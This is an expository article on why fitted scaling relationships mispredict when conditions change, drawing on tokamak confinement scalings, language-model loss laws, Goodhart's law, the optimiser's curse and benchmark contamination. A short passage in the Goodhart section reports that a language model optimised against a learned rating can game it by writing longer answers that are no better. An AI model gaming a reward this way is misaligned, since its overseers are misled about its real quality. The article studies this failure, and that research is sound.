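# Limits of fitted scaling trends when conditions change

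## How a scaling relationship is fitted and used to predict

A scaling relationship is a formula, fitted to past results, that gives a system's performance as a function of inputs such as size, power or data. Engineers and scientists use these formulas to estimate how a system will perform before they build it. The most common kind is the power law, in which the output is proportional to an input raised to a fixed power. Scaling relationships often fit past data closely but mispredict the performance of a system built under different conditions.

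Two fields have kept good records of both outcomes. In magnetic fusion, physicists have fitted formulas for how long a plasma holds its heat and used them to design much larger machines. In machine learning, developers fit formulas for how a model's error falls as they add data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model).

### Energy confinement in tokamaks

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds a hot plasma, a gas of charged particles, with magnetic fields in order to produce fusion. The plasma leaks heat all the time. Physicists measure the leak with the energy confinement time,

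$$\tau_E = \frac{W}{P},$$

where $W$ is the thermal energy in the plasma and $P$ is the power it loses. A plasma that stores 300 megajoules and loses 100 megawatts has a confinement time of 3 seconds. The plasma itself may last far longer than that, since heating replaces what leaks out. For a given heating power, a longer confinement time means more stored energy and a plasma closer to sustaining its own fusion. The quantity therefore mattered a great deal to the designers of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, which is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power at a gain of ten (ten times the heating power that enters from outside).

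Nobody could calculate confinement time reliably from theory. The precise theory of heat loss from particle collisions gave times up to a hundred times longer than those measured in ordinary heated plasmas, according to the *ITER Physics Basis* (1998), a reference work by ITER's expert groups. Turbulence probably caused most of the additional heat loss, but there was no general formula for it. Computer models of the plasma's interior had some success, but their results depended strongly on conditions at the plasma's edge, for which there was no tested model. Designers therefore fitted formulas to measurements from existing tokamaks.

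Simulations can now partly replace empirical projections of ITER's performance. *First global gyrokinetic profile predictions of ITER burning plasma* (Di Siena, Bourdelle and colleagues, 2025) computed the turbulence in ITER's core directly and obtained a gain of 12.2. The main runs took 60,000 node-hours on a supercomputer, and the temperature and density at the outer boundary of the simulated region still came from other models. *Prediction of Performance and Turbulence in ITER Burning Plasmas* (2024) had earlier used a different code and obtained a gain of 9.43, in line with the empirical projections.

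### How logarithms turn a power law into linear regression

A power law with several inputs has the form

$$\tau_E = C\,x_1^{\alpha_1}x_2^{\alpha_2}\cdots x_n^{\alpha_n}.$$

Taking the logarithm of both sides turns the products into sums and brings the powers down as multipliers:

$$\ln\tau_E = \ln C + \alpha_1\ln x_1 + \alpha_2\ln x_2 + \cdots + \alpha_n\ln x_n.$$

The analyst takes the logarithm of every measurement and uses ordinary linear regression to find the constant and exponents that minimize the sum of squared errors. With one input, the result is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and its slope is the exponent.

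An exponent measures how strongly the output responds to one input while the others stay fixed. Doubling an input with exponent 1 doubles the output, and doubling an input with exponent 2 quadruples it. With an exponent of −0.69, doubling the input cuts the output to 62% of what it was.

The fit never passes through every point. The gap between a measured logarithm and the fitted one is the residual, and a residual of 0.1 means that the measurement lies about 10% above the formula. Analysts often summarise the residuals by their root-mean-square size. They also quote R-squared, the share of the variation in the data that the formula accounts for:

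$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared residuals}}{\text{sum of squared deviations from the mean}}.$$

An R-squared of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. On data not used in the fit, R-squared can be negative, which means the predictions are worse than guessing the average.

R-squared depends on both the size of the errors and the spread of the data. In *First analysis of the updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database*, Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues (2018) fitted one formula to measurements from 18 tokamaks and others to single machines. The fit to the German tokamak ASDEX alone had typical errors of 17% and an R-squared of 0.71. The fit to all the machines had slightly larger errors, 19%, but an R-squared of 0.96. Its R-squared is higher because confinement times across the whole collection range from about a millisecond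 to about a second, so errors of 19% are small compared with the spread.

Several different formulas can fit the same data with a high R-squared. Yushmanov, Takizuka and colleagues (1990), in *Scalings for tokamak energy confinement*, compared seven candidate formulas on the same database and found R-squared values between 0.92 and 0.98. They noted that each new analysis in earlier work had usually produced another formula that fitted the existing data but gave different predictions for machines outside it.

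### IPB98(y,2) and the prediction for ITER

The standard formula of 1998, known as IPB98(y,2), describes H-mode, a state of high confinement in which ITER is to run. It is

$$\tau_E = 0.0562\;I^{0.93}B^{0.15}n^{0.41}P^{-0.69}R^{1.97}\kappa^{0.78}\varepsilon^{0.58}M^{0.19},$$

with the result in seconds. The table defines each input and works through the calculation for ITER, using the operating values that Verdoolaege and colleagues list. Each factor is the ITER value raised to its exponent, and the last column multiplies the factors together one at a time, starting from 0.0562.

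| Input | ITER value | Exponent | Factor | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I$, electric current in the plasma (megaamperes) | 15 | 0.93 | 12.41 | 0.697 |
| $B$, magnetic field along the ring (teslas) | 5.3 | 0.15 | 1.284 | 0.896 |
| $n$, average electron density along a line through the plasma (10¹⁹ per cubic metre) | 10.3 | 0.41 | 2.602 | 2.33 |
| $P$, loss power (megawatts) | 87 | −0.69 | 0.0459 | 0.107 |
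| $R$, major radius, from the centre of the ring to the middle of the plasma (metres) | 6.2 | 1.97 | 36.39 | 3.89 |
| $\kappa$, elongation, the area of the plasma's cross-section divided by that of a circle of the same width | 1.70 | 0.78 | 1.513 | 5.89 |
| $\varepsilon$, inverse aspect ratio, half the plasma's width divided by $R$ | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.516 | 3.04 |
| $M$, average ion mass (atomic mass units) | 2.5 | 0.19 | 1.190 | 3.62 |

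The answer, about 3.6 seconds, is also the figure that Sonnino, Sonnino and colleagues (2014), in *Determination of the Dynamic ITER Energy Confinement Time Scalings*, quote for ITER. At a loss power of 87 megawatts it corresponds to some 315 megajoules of stored energy. (The *ITER Physics Basis* lists 4.9 seconds for the same formula because it refers to an earlier operating point with a loss power of 180 megawatts.)

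Two of the exponents strongly influenced the machine's design. Doubling the major radius alone multiplies the confinement time by 3.9, which is a strong argument for building a large machine. Increasing the heating power helps much less. Stored energy is confinement time multiplied by power, so it grows only as $P^{0.31}$, and doubling the power raises it by just 24%.

A prediction should also include a range of uncertainty. *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* predicts an energy confinement time of 3.7 seconds at a slightly different level of heating, with a 95% interval of ±28%, or roughly 2.7 to 4.7 seconds. A version of the 2020 standard fit, ITPA20, predicts 2.9 seconds for ITER, for reasons covered in the discussion of predictors that rose together.

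### The loss formula for language models

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss is its average prediction error on text held back from training, and lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and described their losses with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

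where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the error that an ideal predictor would still make, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with $N$ is the extra error from using a model of finite size, and the term with $D$ is the extra error from training it on a finite amount of text. The formula remains in use: *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same five constants, and notes that doing so takes good results across a broad spread of model sizes and data amounts.

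Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, corrected the published constants by refitting 240 of the training runs, which they recovered from a graph in the original paper. They estimated $E = 1.8172$, with $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$ for the model-size term and $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$ for the data term.

The original fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding added further error. The paper printed a data exponent of 0.2849 as 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, because a small error in an exponent has a larger effect when the input is very large.

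Because of the floor $E$, only the part of the loss above $E$ follows a power law, so a plot of total loss against model size on logarithmic axes flattens as it nears $E$ instead of following a straight line. This bend is easy to miss over a short range of model sizes. If data are unlimited, so that the last term vanishes, the corrected formula gives a loss of 2.61 at 100 million parameters and 2.17 at a billion. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic axes gives 1.51 at 100 billion parameters. The formula gives 1.89 at that size, and a minimum of 1.82 for a model of any size.

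With a floor, the simple regression above also no longer works, because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. So Hoffmann and colleagues had to search for the constants numerically, from many starting guesses.

Developers use the formula mostly to divide a budget. Training compute $C$ is roughly $6ND$, so a fixed budget buys either a larger model or more training text. The loss is lowest where a further shift from one to the other gains nothing, which happens when

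$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The best model size therefore grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. With the corrected constants, the exponent is 0.51, so model size and the amount of training text should grow at nearly the same rate. Earlier advice favoured model size much more heavily, and the disagreement comes from differences in training choices.

### Interpolation and two kinds of extrapolation

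Interpolation is prediction within conditions that the data already cover. Extrapolation in range means going past the largest or smallest value of some input, as with a tokamak larger than any in the database. A prediction can also be an extrapolation when every input is within its own range, if the data do not cover that combination of inputs. A table of minimum and maximum values will not reveal this second kind of extrapolation.

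Yushmanov and colleagues defined a shape index from the major radius, the minor radius (half the plasma's width) and the elongation. It was close to 1 in nearly every tokamak in their database, typically between 0.8 and 1.1. A machine with the two radii of the Japanese tokamak JT-60 and the elongation of the American DIII-D would have an index of about 1.4, even though each of its dimensions would fall within the range of the database. ITER as planned in 1990 had an index of 1.6 and was also larger than any existing machine. The data held almost no information about how confinement changes as the index rises to such values.

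How much accuracy falls depends on the direction of extrapolation. In *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a power law to part of a database of 7,546 measurements and predicted the rest. R-squared was 0.92 when they held back measurements at random, which tests interpolation, but 0.35 when they held back every measurement with a major radius above 3 metres. Part of that fall may come from a narrower spread in the held-back group, but Wang and colleagues also describe the predictions as biased. When they held back the tokamaks with the fattest rings (an inverse aspect ratio above 0.5), R-squared was negative for every kind of model they tried.

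Even these tests mix the two kinds of extrapolation. The group with large radii contained all the measurements from JT-60U, so the test involved a new machine as well as a larger size. Wang and colleagues call such cases "compound shifts".

Language models have the same problem to a lesser degree. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the line of lowest loss for each amount of compute bends slightly. When they fitted straight lines separately to the first, middle and last thirds of the points, they got different projections for large models.

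### What a fit assumes about everything it leaves out

IPB98(y,2) has eight inputs, and the loss formula has two. Anyone who predicts with either formula assumes that every other factor either has no effect or keeps the same relation to the inputs as it had in the data, and the formula's output does not show when this stops being true.

Fusion researchers knew this from the start. Yushmanov and colleagues called the usual eight variables incomplete, since losses also depend on where the heat is deposited and how the plasma interacts with the wall. The *ITER Physics Basis* named the pressure of neutral gas at the edge and the speed of the plasma's rotation as possible hidden parameters. It also noted that a single power law assumes one turbulence mechanism throughout the plasma, which seemed unlikely for ITER because its core and edge probably lose heat by different processes. More than twenty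 years later, *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database* (2021) still called for data on hidden variables in its abstract.

Prediction intervals depend on the same assumption. For the earlier ITER design, the *ITER Physics Basis* calculated a 95% interval of 4.4 to 6.8 seconds, assuming that the power law was essentially correct and included every major influence. Its contributors knew this was only approximately true. Allowing for other plausible formulas widened the interval to 3.5 to 8.0 seconds.

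The loss formula does not account for the kind of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a fit of the same equation to diffusion models, which generate text by a different procedure from most language models. The exponents were similar, but the best use of a given amount of compute was a correspondingly smaller model trained on 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. Acting on a fit can also disturb the relationships it depends on, which is the problem Goodhart's law describes.

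### Why the fits are worth using

Still, a good fit summarizes many measurements with few constants. IPB98(y,2) uses nine to reproduce 1,310 measurements with a typical error of 14.5%. It also includes the effects of physical processes that nobody can yet compute, because those processes affected the machines that supplied the data. The 1998 projections were fairly stable too. When the analysts removed each tokamak from the database in turn, or raised or lowered its confinement times by 10%, the prediction for ITER moved by as much as 20% in only a few cases. This suggests that errors in any one machine's data would have a limited effect on the prediction, but these tests cannot detect the effect of a condition that all the machines shared.

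ITER's designers relied on the formula directly. Slides from EFDA, the European fusion research agreement, list IPB98(y,2) among the physics design rules for the redesigned machine. The plan for a gain of ten assumes that confinement will exactly match the formula's prediction (Sips and colleagues, 2018, *Assessment of the baseline scenario at q95 ~ 3 for ITER*).

ITER has yet to test that prediction, but Hoffmann and colleagues tested theirs. One of their methods used training budgets of up to $3\times10^{21}$ operations, and they projected the result to a budget about 190 times as large, which had been used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. The fits indicated that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would do better. They built such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. Chinchilla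 also used a better optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), so its advantage may not be due entirely to the change in model size and amount of text.

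## Goodhart's law and the effect of optimising against a fit

People use scaling relationships to choose a design, a budget or a policy. The choice can change the relationship itself, or it can select the cases where the formula is wrong. People usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who stated it in 1975 while he was an economist at the Bank of England.

### The monetary origin of the law

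In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for money supply growth. They wanted to control inflation, and past data showed a stable relation between money and national income. Economists at the Bank of England had fitted equations for how much money people and companies would hold, given real income, prices and interest rates. Like the tokamak formulas, these equations were linear in logarithms.

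In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Hacche fitted money-demand equations to data from late 1963 to autumn 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew faster than predicted in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight of those the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, had only two errors of that size.

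Hacche considered three explanations: the equation left out something important, its coefficients were inaccurate, or the structure of the economy had changed. He put most weight on structural change. In 1971 the Bank had abolished ceilings on lending, and the large banks had given up their agreement on interest rates. The banks began to compete for large deposits, which made interest-bearing money more attractive to hold. The old data could not have shown how strongly depositors would respond. In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) recalled that the cartel had fixed relative interest rates for decades, so nobody had experience of what happened when those rates moved. Hacche had included deposit rates in the pre-1971 equations and found no significant effect. After he extended the data to the end of 1972 and added the rate on certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for large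 deposits), the growth of M3 was easier to explain.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart said that any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account, describes this as a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The oil shock and high inflation could have weakened the old relationships anyway, but in most countries the breakdown was worst for whichever measure of money the authorities had chosen as their target. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

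The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) named M3 as the law's prime example. Hacche's evidence fits the law less well than this suggests, because he blamed the break in the relationship on new banking rules, which would have disturbed it even if nobody had wanted to control M3.

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas published a related argument, now known as the Lucas critique. A fitted economic equation has the form $y = f(x, \theta)$, where the coefficients $\theta$ describe how people respond to circumstances. Their responses depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes $\theta$, which means that an equation fitted under the old policy can mispredict the effects of the new one. Goodhart's law includes the core of this argument but is somewhat broader, since officials who set a target may also change their own behaviour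 to report success.

The Lucas critique applies only where people change their behaviour in response to new conditions. It cannot explain why a tokamak would miss its predicted confinement time, because a plasma does not respond to physicists' expectations. It could apply to language models, whose developers respond to the scores that others use to judge their models.

### Four ways in which a proxy can fail

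Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, a measured quantity used in place of the goal. They write $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the proxy, and imagine a regulator who accepts only states where $M$ is above some threshold. In most uses of a scaling relationship, $M$ is the predicted performance and $G$ is the performance of the finished machine or model.

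**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise:

$$M = G + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

A state with a very high $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and a large $\varepsilon$, so $G$ falls short of $M$. A designer who compares many candidates and builds the one with the best prediction faces this shortfall even if all the candidates lie well inside the range of past data.

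The damage from optimising a measure depends on how often very large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak effect. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure $M$ and the goal $G$ become negatively correlated among the top values of $M$, so selecting more strictly on $M$ makes the outcome worse.

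**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. One cause is a formula that is too simple. The proxy is then

$$M = G(s) + \delta(s),$$

where $s$ is the state of the system and the error $\delta$ is small in the region that supplied the data but large elsewhere. The straight line through the losses of two small language models in the previous section has this fault, because it omits the floor $E$.

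The other cause is a change of regime, where different processes take over beyond some point $a$:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x, & M \le a \\ M + y, & M > a. \end{cases}$$

Data from below a threshold can precisely establish the relationship that holds there and still contain no information about the relationship above it. A trend fitted to tokamak plasma data can fail in this way when the plasma enters a different operating state. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

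**Causal Goodhart** requires an intervention. Suppose a shared cause $X$ drives both quantities, so that $M = X + \varepsilon_M$ and $G = X + \varepsilon_G$. The two rise and fall together as $X$ varies, but raising $M$ by another route leaves $G$ unchanged. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measures what happens when a language model optimises against a learned rating of its answers, gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so the rating may come to reward length, and the model can then write longer answers that are no better. A scaling trend fails in the same way when two inputs rose together in past machines and a designer increases only the one that did not matter.

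**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another agent with its own goals. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the regulator's proxy is $M_R = G_R + X$, and an agent selects states by the metric $M_A = G_A \cdot X$, where $G_A$ is what the agent wants. States that score well on $M_A$ tend to have both a large $X$ and a large $G_A$. When the regulator later selects for high $M_R$, it favours those states because of their large $X$, and so serves the agent's goal.

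Benchmarks resemble another of their models more closely, the cobra effect. Its name comes from a story about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, whereupon some people bred cobras to kill. The reward adds the regulator's proxy to what the agent already wanted,

$$G_A^{\text{new}} = G_A^{\text{old}} + M_R,$$

and the agent looks for some other cause $Y$ that raises $M_R$. $Y$ had been constant or unobserved while the regulator studied the relationship, so the regulator's formula ignores it. For a developer who wants high test scores, $Y$ can be training material that resembles the test. Scores then rise at a given amount of compute, and the old trend no longer describes new models.

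### Whether extrapolation error counts

Writers disagree about how much of this counts as Goodhart's law. On the broad view, any breakdown at extreme values of a proxy counts. Critics say that leaving the range of the data is ordinary extrapolation error, which statisticians understood long before 1975, and that it becomes a Goodhart effect only if optimisation caused the departure. Some would restrict the term further, to cases where the proxy stops tracking the goal while both are within their usual ranges, as when artificial sweetener makes food sweet without adding calories. Manheim and Garrabrant's paper partly supports both main positions. They describe out-of-sample prediction as a form of extremal Goodhart, but their definition requires that optimisation cause the collapse.

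A hypothetical pair of tokamaks shows what depends on the answer. Suppose that confinement time grows as the major radius to the power 1.97 up to 4 metres, as in IPB98(y,2), but only to the power 1.5 beyond that. Two teams each build a machine with a radius of 6.2 metres. The first team searched through many designs and chose this size because the formula favoured it. The second inherited a building that would hold only a machine of exactly this size, and consulted the formula afterwards. Both predictions are too high by the same factor,

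$$\left(\frac{6.2}{4}\right)^{1.97-1.5} \approx 1.23.$$

On the broad view both teams have met Goodhart's law. If optimisation must be the cause, only the first team has.

The physics and the 23% error are the same in both cases, so the label doesn't help explain why the formula failed. The label is useful before anyone knows the true exponent. Searching with the formula favours designs with high predicted values, including those whose predictions are too high, so the first team should expect its error to be optimistic. The second team didn't use the formula to choose its size, so its prediction could as easily be too low. The first team could also have limited its search to sizes that the data covered. The narrower definition is therefore more useful to a forecaster, because it separates errors with a likely direction from errors without one.

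ITER's designers fall somewhere between the two teams. They used IPB98(y,2) as a design rule, but a machine meant to produce 500 megawatts would probably have been larger than its predecessors under any of the rival formulas.

### How selection inflates the winner's prediction

The regressional effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an engineer has twenty designs that would all perform equally well. Each design's predicted performance has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.15 in logarithms, or about 15%. The engineer builds the design with the best prediction.

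Let $F(z)$ be the probability that a single error is below $z$ standard deviations. All twenty errors are below $z$ with probability $F(z)^{20}$. Differentiating gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \cdot 20\,F(z)^{19} f(z)\,dz \approx 1.87,$$

where $f$ is the normal density. The winner's prediction is therefore too high by $1.87 \times 0.15 = 0.28$ in logarithms on average. Since $e^{0.28} = 1.32$, the overprediction is roughly 32%. No single prediction was biased before the engineer chose among them.

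| Equally good designs | Average error of the winner (standard deviations) | Overprediction with 15% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 14% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 19% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 26% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 32% |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) gives a short proof that it holds for any set of unbiased estimates. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, while its true value is no higher. Its error, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which averages zero.

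Overprediction is greatest when the designs are equally good. It shrinks when they differ in quality, because the best design more often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options with equal gaps between their true values. The winner's average error is 0.85 standard deviations with no gap, 0.54 with a gap of one standard deviation, and 0.21 with a gap of two. Their original paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a fault in the simulation, so the error shrinks more slowly as the gap widens than they first thought.

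Errors that all the designs share have a different effect. Write each design's error as $c + e_i$, where $c$ is common to all twenty and $e_i$ belongs to one design. Adding the same $c$ to every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged, so selection works only on the $e_i$. If the common part accounts for a fraction $\rho$ of the variance, the average overprediction in logarithms is

$$1.87 \times 0.15 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

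With $\rho = 0.8$ the result is 0.125, or about 13%. With $\rho = 1$ selection adds no bias. This does not make the prediction more accurate, because the predictions for the whole group may be 15% too high or too low, and comparing the designs with one another will not reveal the error.

One of Smith and Winkler's examples is a set of rival plans for developing an oil field, which all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. Tokamak designs based on a single formula have even more in common, because an error in the exponent on major radius changes the predictions for two machines of similar size by almost the same amount.

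It would also be a mistake to insert the 14.5% scatter around IPB98(y,2) into the calculation above, because much of that scatter may come from features that the formula leaves out. These features do not affect the ranking, and as long as they are unrelated to the formula's inputs, the design with the highest prediction is no more likely than the others to be harmed by them. Selection favours designs whose predictions are inflated by errors in the formula itself, such as a wrong exponent. The full 32% is more realistic where every candidate gets its own noisy estimate, as when a developer compares twenty ways of training a language model with one small trial run each.

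Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction with some scepticism and move it towards what one would have expected beforehand. If $m$ is the expected average (in logarithms), $\tau$ the spread of true performance among the designs and $\sigma$ the size of the independent errors, the corrected prediction is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\text{prediction} - m).$$

When $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 0.15, the correction halves the winner's apparent lead. When the designs are equally good, $\tau$ is zero and the correction removes the lead entirely. Ben-Haim points out that the prior probabilities are hard to obtain. Past designs may provide a reasonable $\tau$ for familiar machines, but they are little help in estimating it for a new kind.

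### When developers train for the test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks for comparing models. Developers advertise their scores, so they have good reason to prepare their models for the questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measures how this preparation affects a scaling trend. The study covers 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks that were influential at the time, MMLU (multiple-choice questions about general knowledge) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems).

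They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as putting instructions and worked answers into the main training data. Then they fitted accuracy $A$ to training compute $C$:

$$A = a\,\max(0,\ \log C - c) + \theta T + r.$$

Here $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, $c$ is the point below which models do no better than guessing, and $T$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ therefore measures how much newer models outperform older ones at equal compute. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. A forecast that extended the older trend would have been much too low.

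Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that newer models had simply been trained more on this kind of question. To correct for this, they gave every model the same additional training before the test: about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved greatly and newer ones only a little. Afterwards, $\theta$ was small and no longer statistically significant on either benchmark.

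Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave the extra training to only some of the older models. This reproduced a gap of similar size, which vanished once all the models had received more of the training. In the second, they changed the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the test compared how probable a model found each answer, but they had a large one when the same questions were multiple choice. On MMLU, switching from multiple choice to comparing probabilities removed the advantage. Memorised answers would probably have helped in either format, so most of the gain seems to come from skill at multiple-choice questions.

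The mathematics result is harder to interpret. A model trained on 600,000 problems has arguably learned some mathematics as well as how to pass GSM8K, and the correction cannot separate the two. It also does not prove that newer models had no other advantages, since heavy extra training could hide real differences in what the models had learned earlier. Still, the correction reduces the apparent improvement after November 2023 in the best scores for a given amount of compute by a factor of six.

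Equal preparation also made the trend easier to fit. Among older models, a straight line of MMLU accuracy against the logarithm of compute had an R-squared of 0.63. After each model was trained on 64,000 examples, the R-squared rose to 0.95, and models began to beat random guessing at about $6\times10^{20}$ operations instead of $10^{22}$. Optimising for the benchmark had weakened the relationship between compute and accuracy because some developers did much more of it than others.

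### Contamination and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Training on the test itself, known as contamination, differs from practising the same kind of task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists three ways information about a test can reach a model. Training and test items may come from the same source, test items may be near-copies of training items, which a search for identical text misses, and developers may learn about a hidden test by submitting to it repeatedly.

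Test questions that leak into training data do not always raise scores by much. *The Contamination Paradox* attributes conflicting earlier results to differences in how many parameters a model has available for memorising a test and how much memorising it would reduce the training loss. A forecaster therefore cannot correct every score for contamination by subtracting the same amount. Outsiders usually cannot measure the overlap between training and test data, because they have no access to the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that most models had no public figures for it.

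Some developers check their training data for overlap with benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. This kind of check can find copied questions, but it would miss training material that teaches a test's format without repeating its questions.

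Both contamination and faulty marking affected SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of programming ability. It contains 500 real software problems from public code repositories, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark had caused the slowdown.

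Engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. For example, some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. If correct solutions fail on all the faulty problems, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%, so the slowdown may have come largely from this limit on scores.

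Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem did not mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. A curve fitted to these scores would therefore combine a ceiling caused by faulty tests with a rise caused by leaked answers, and neither has a stable relation to compute.

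OpenAI found that contamination was rarer and less severe in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and recommended it as a replacement. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

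## Changes of operating regime in tokamaks

From the 1970s onward, physicists changed how they ran tokamaks, starting with the heating and later changing the plasma's edge and the wall material. After each change, the existing confinement formula mispredicted the new plasmas, by between about 10% and a factor of almost five. Confinement was better than predicted in only one of these cases.

### Confinement that rose with density

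The first tokamaks had one source of heat. The current that flows through the plasma warms it much as a current warms a wire, and physicists call this ohmic heating. In the 1970s experiments on Alcator, a small tokamak with a strong magnetic field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that denser plasmas held their heat for longer. The Alcator scaling was roughly

$$\tau_E \approx 0.5\,n\,a^2,$$

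where $a$ is the minor radius in metres and $n$ is the density, here in units of 10²⁰ per cubic metre. Larger machines did not follow its dependence on size. Its successor, the neo-Alcator scaling, is in one common form

$$\tau_E \approx 0.07\,n\,q\,a\,R^2.$$

The new input $q$ is the safety factor, the number of times a magnetic field line goes round the ring the long way for each turn the short way. It is roughly $5a^2\kappa B/(RI)$.

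Doubling every dimension of a machine at the same density and safety factor multiplies the predicted confinement time by four under Alcator scaling and by eight under neo-Alcator scaling. Early results from TFTR, a large tokamak at Princeton, favoured neo-Alcator. *Initial confinement studies of ohmically heated plasmas* (1984) reports confinement times of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at densities of 0.1 to 0.25 in the same units, and a comparison with two smaller Princeton machines supported growth with the cube of size. For a machine of TFTR's dimensions with a safety factor of 3, neo-Alcator gives 0.11 to 0.26 seconds at these densities.

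*Understanding LOC/SOC phenomenology in tokamaks*, by Rice, Citrin and colleagues, reviewed results from nearly 20 devices. Even in ohmic plasmas, confinement rose linearly with density only until a product that includes the density and the edge safety factor passed a critical value, and then it levelled off. The strength of the turbulence changed dramatically at the same point, and the plasma's rotation could reverse direction. On Alcator C-Mod, a later machine at the same institute, ohmic confinement did not depend on density and could reach two to three times the neo-Alcator value.

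### External heating and L-mode

Ohmic heating weakens as a plasma gets hotter, because its electrical resistance falls. To approach fusion temperatures, physicists had to add power from outside, mostly with beams of fast neutral atoms. The plasmas did get hotter, but the confinement time fell as the power rose. In 1984 Robert Goldston of Princeton published a formula for beam-heated plasmas, which Yushmanov and colleagues restate as

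$$\tau_E = 0.03\,M^{0.5}\,I\,R^{1.75}\,a^{-0.37}\,\kappa^{0.5}\,P^{-0.5}.$$

Unlike neo-Alcator scaling, Goldston's formula has no density term. It also reverses the effect of current. Raising the current at a fixed magnetic field lowers the safety factor, so neo-Alcator predicts worse confinement, while Goldston's formula predicts that doubling the current doubles the confinement time. Power has an exponent of −0.5 in Goldston's formula, so four times the power gives only twice the stored energy, rather than the four times predicted by neo-Alcator, which has no power term.

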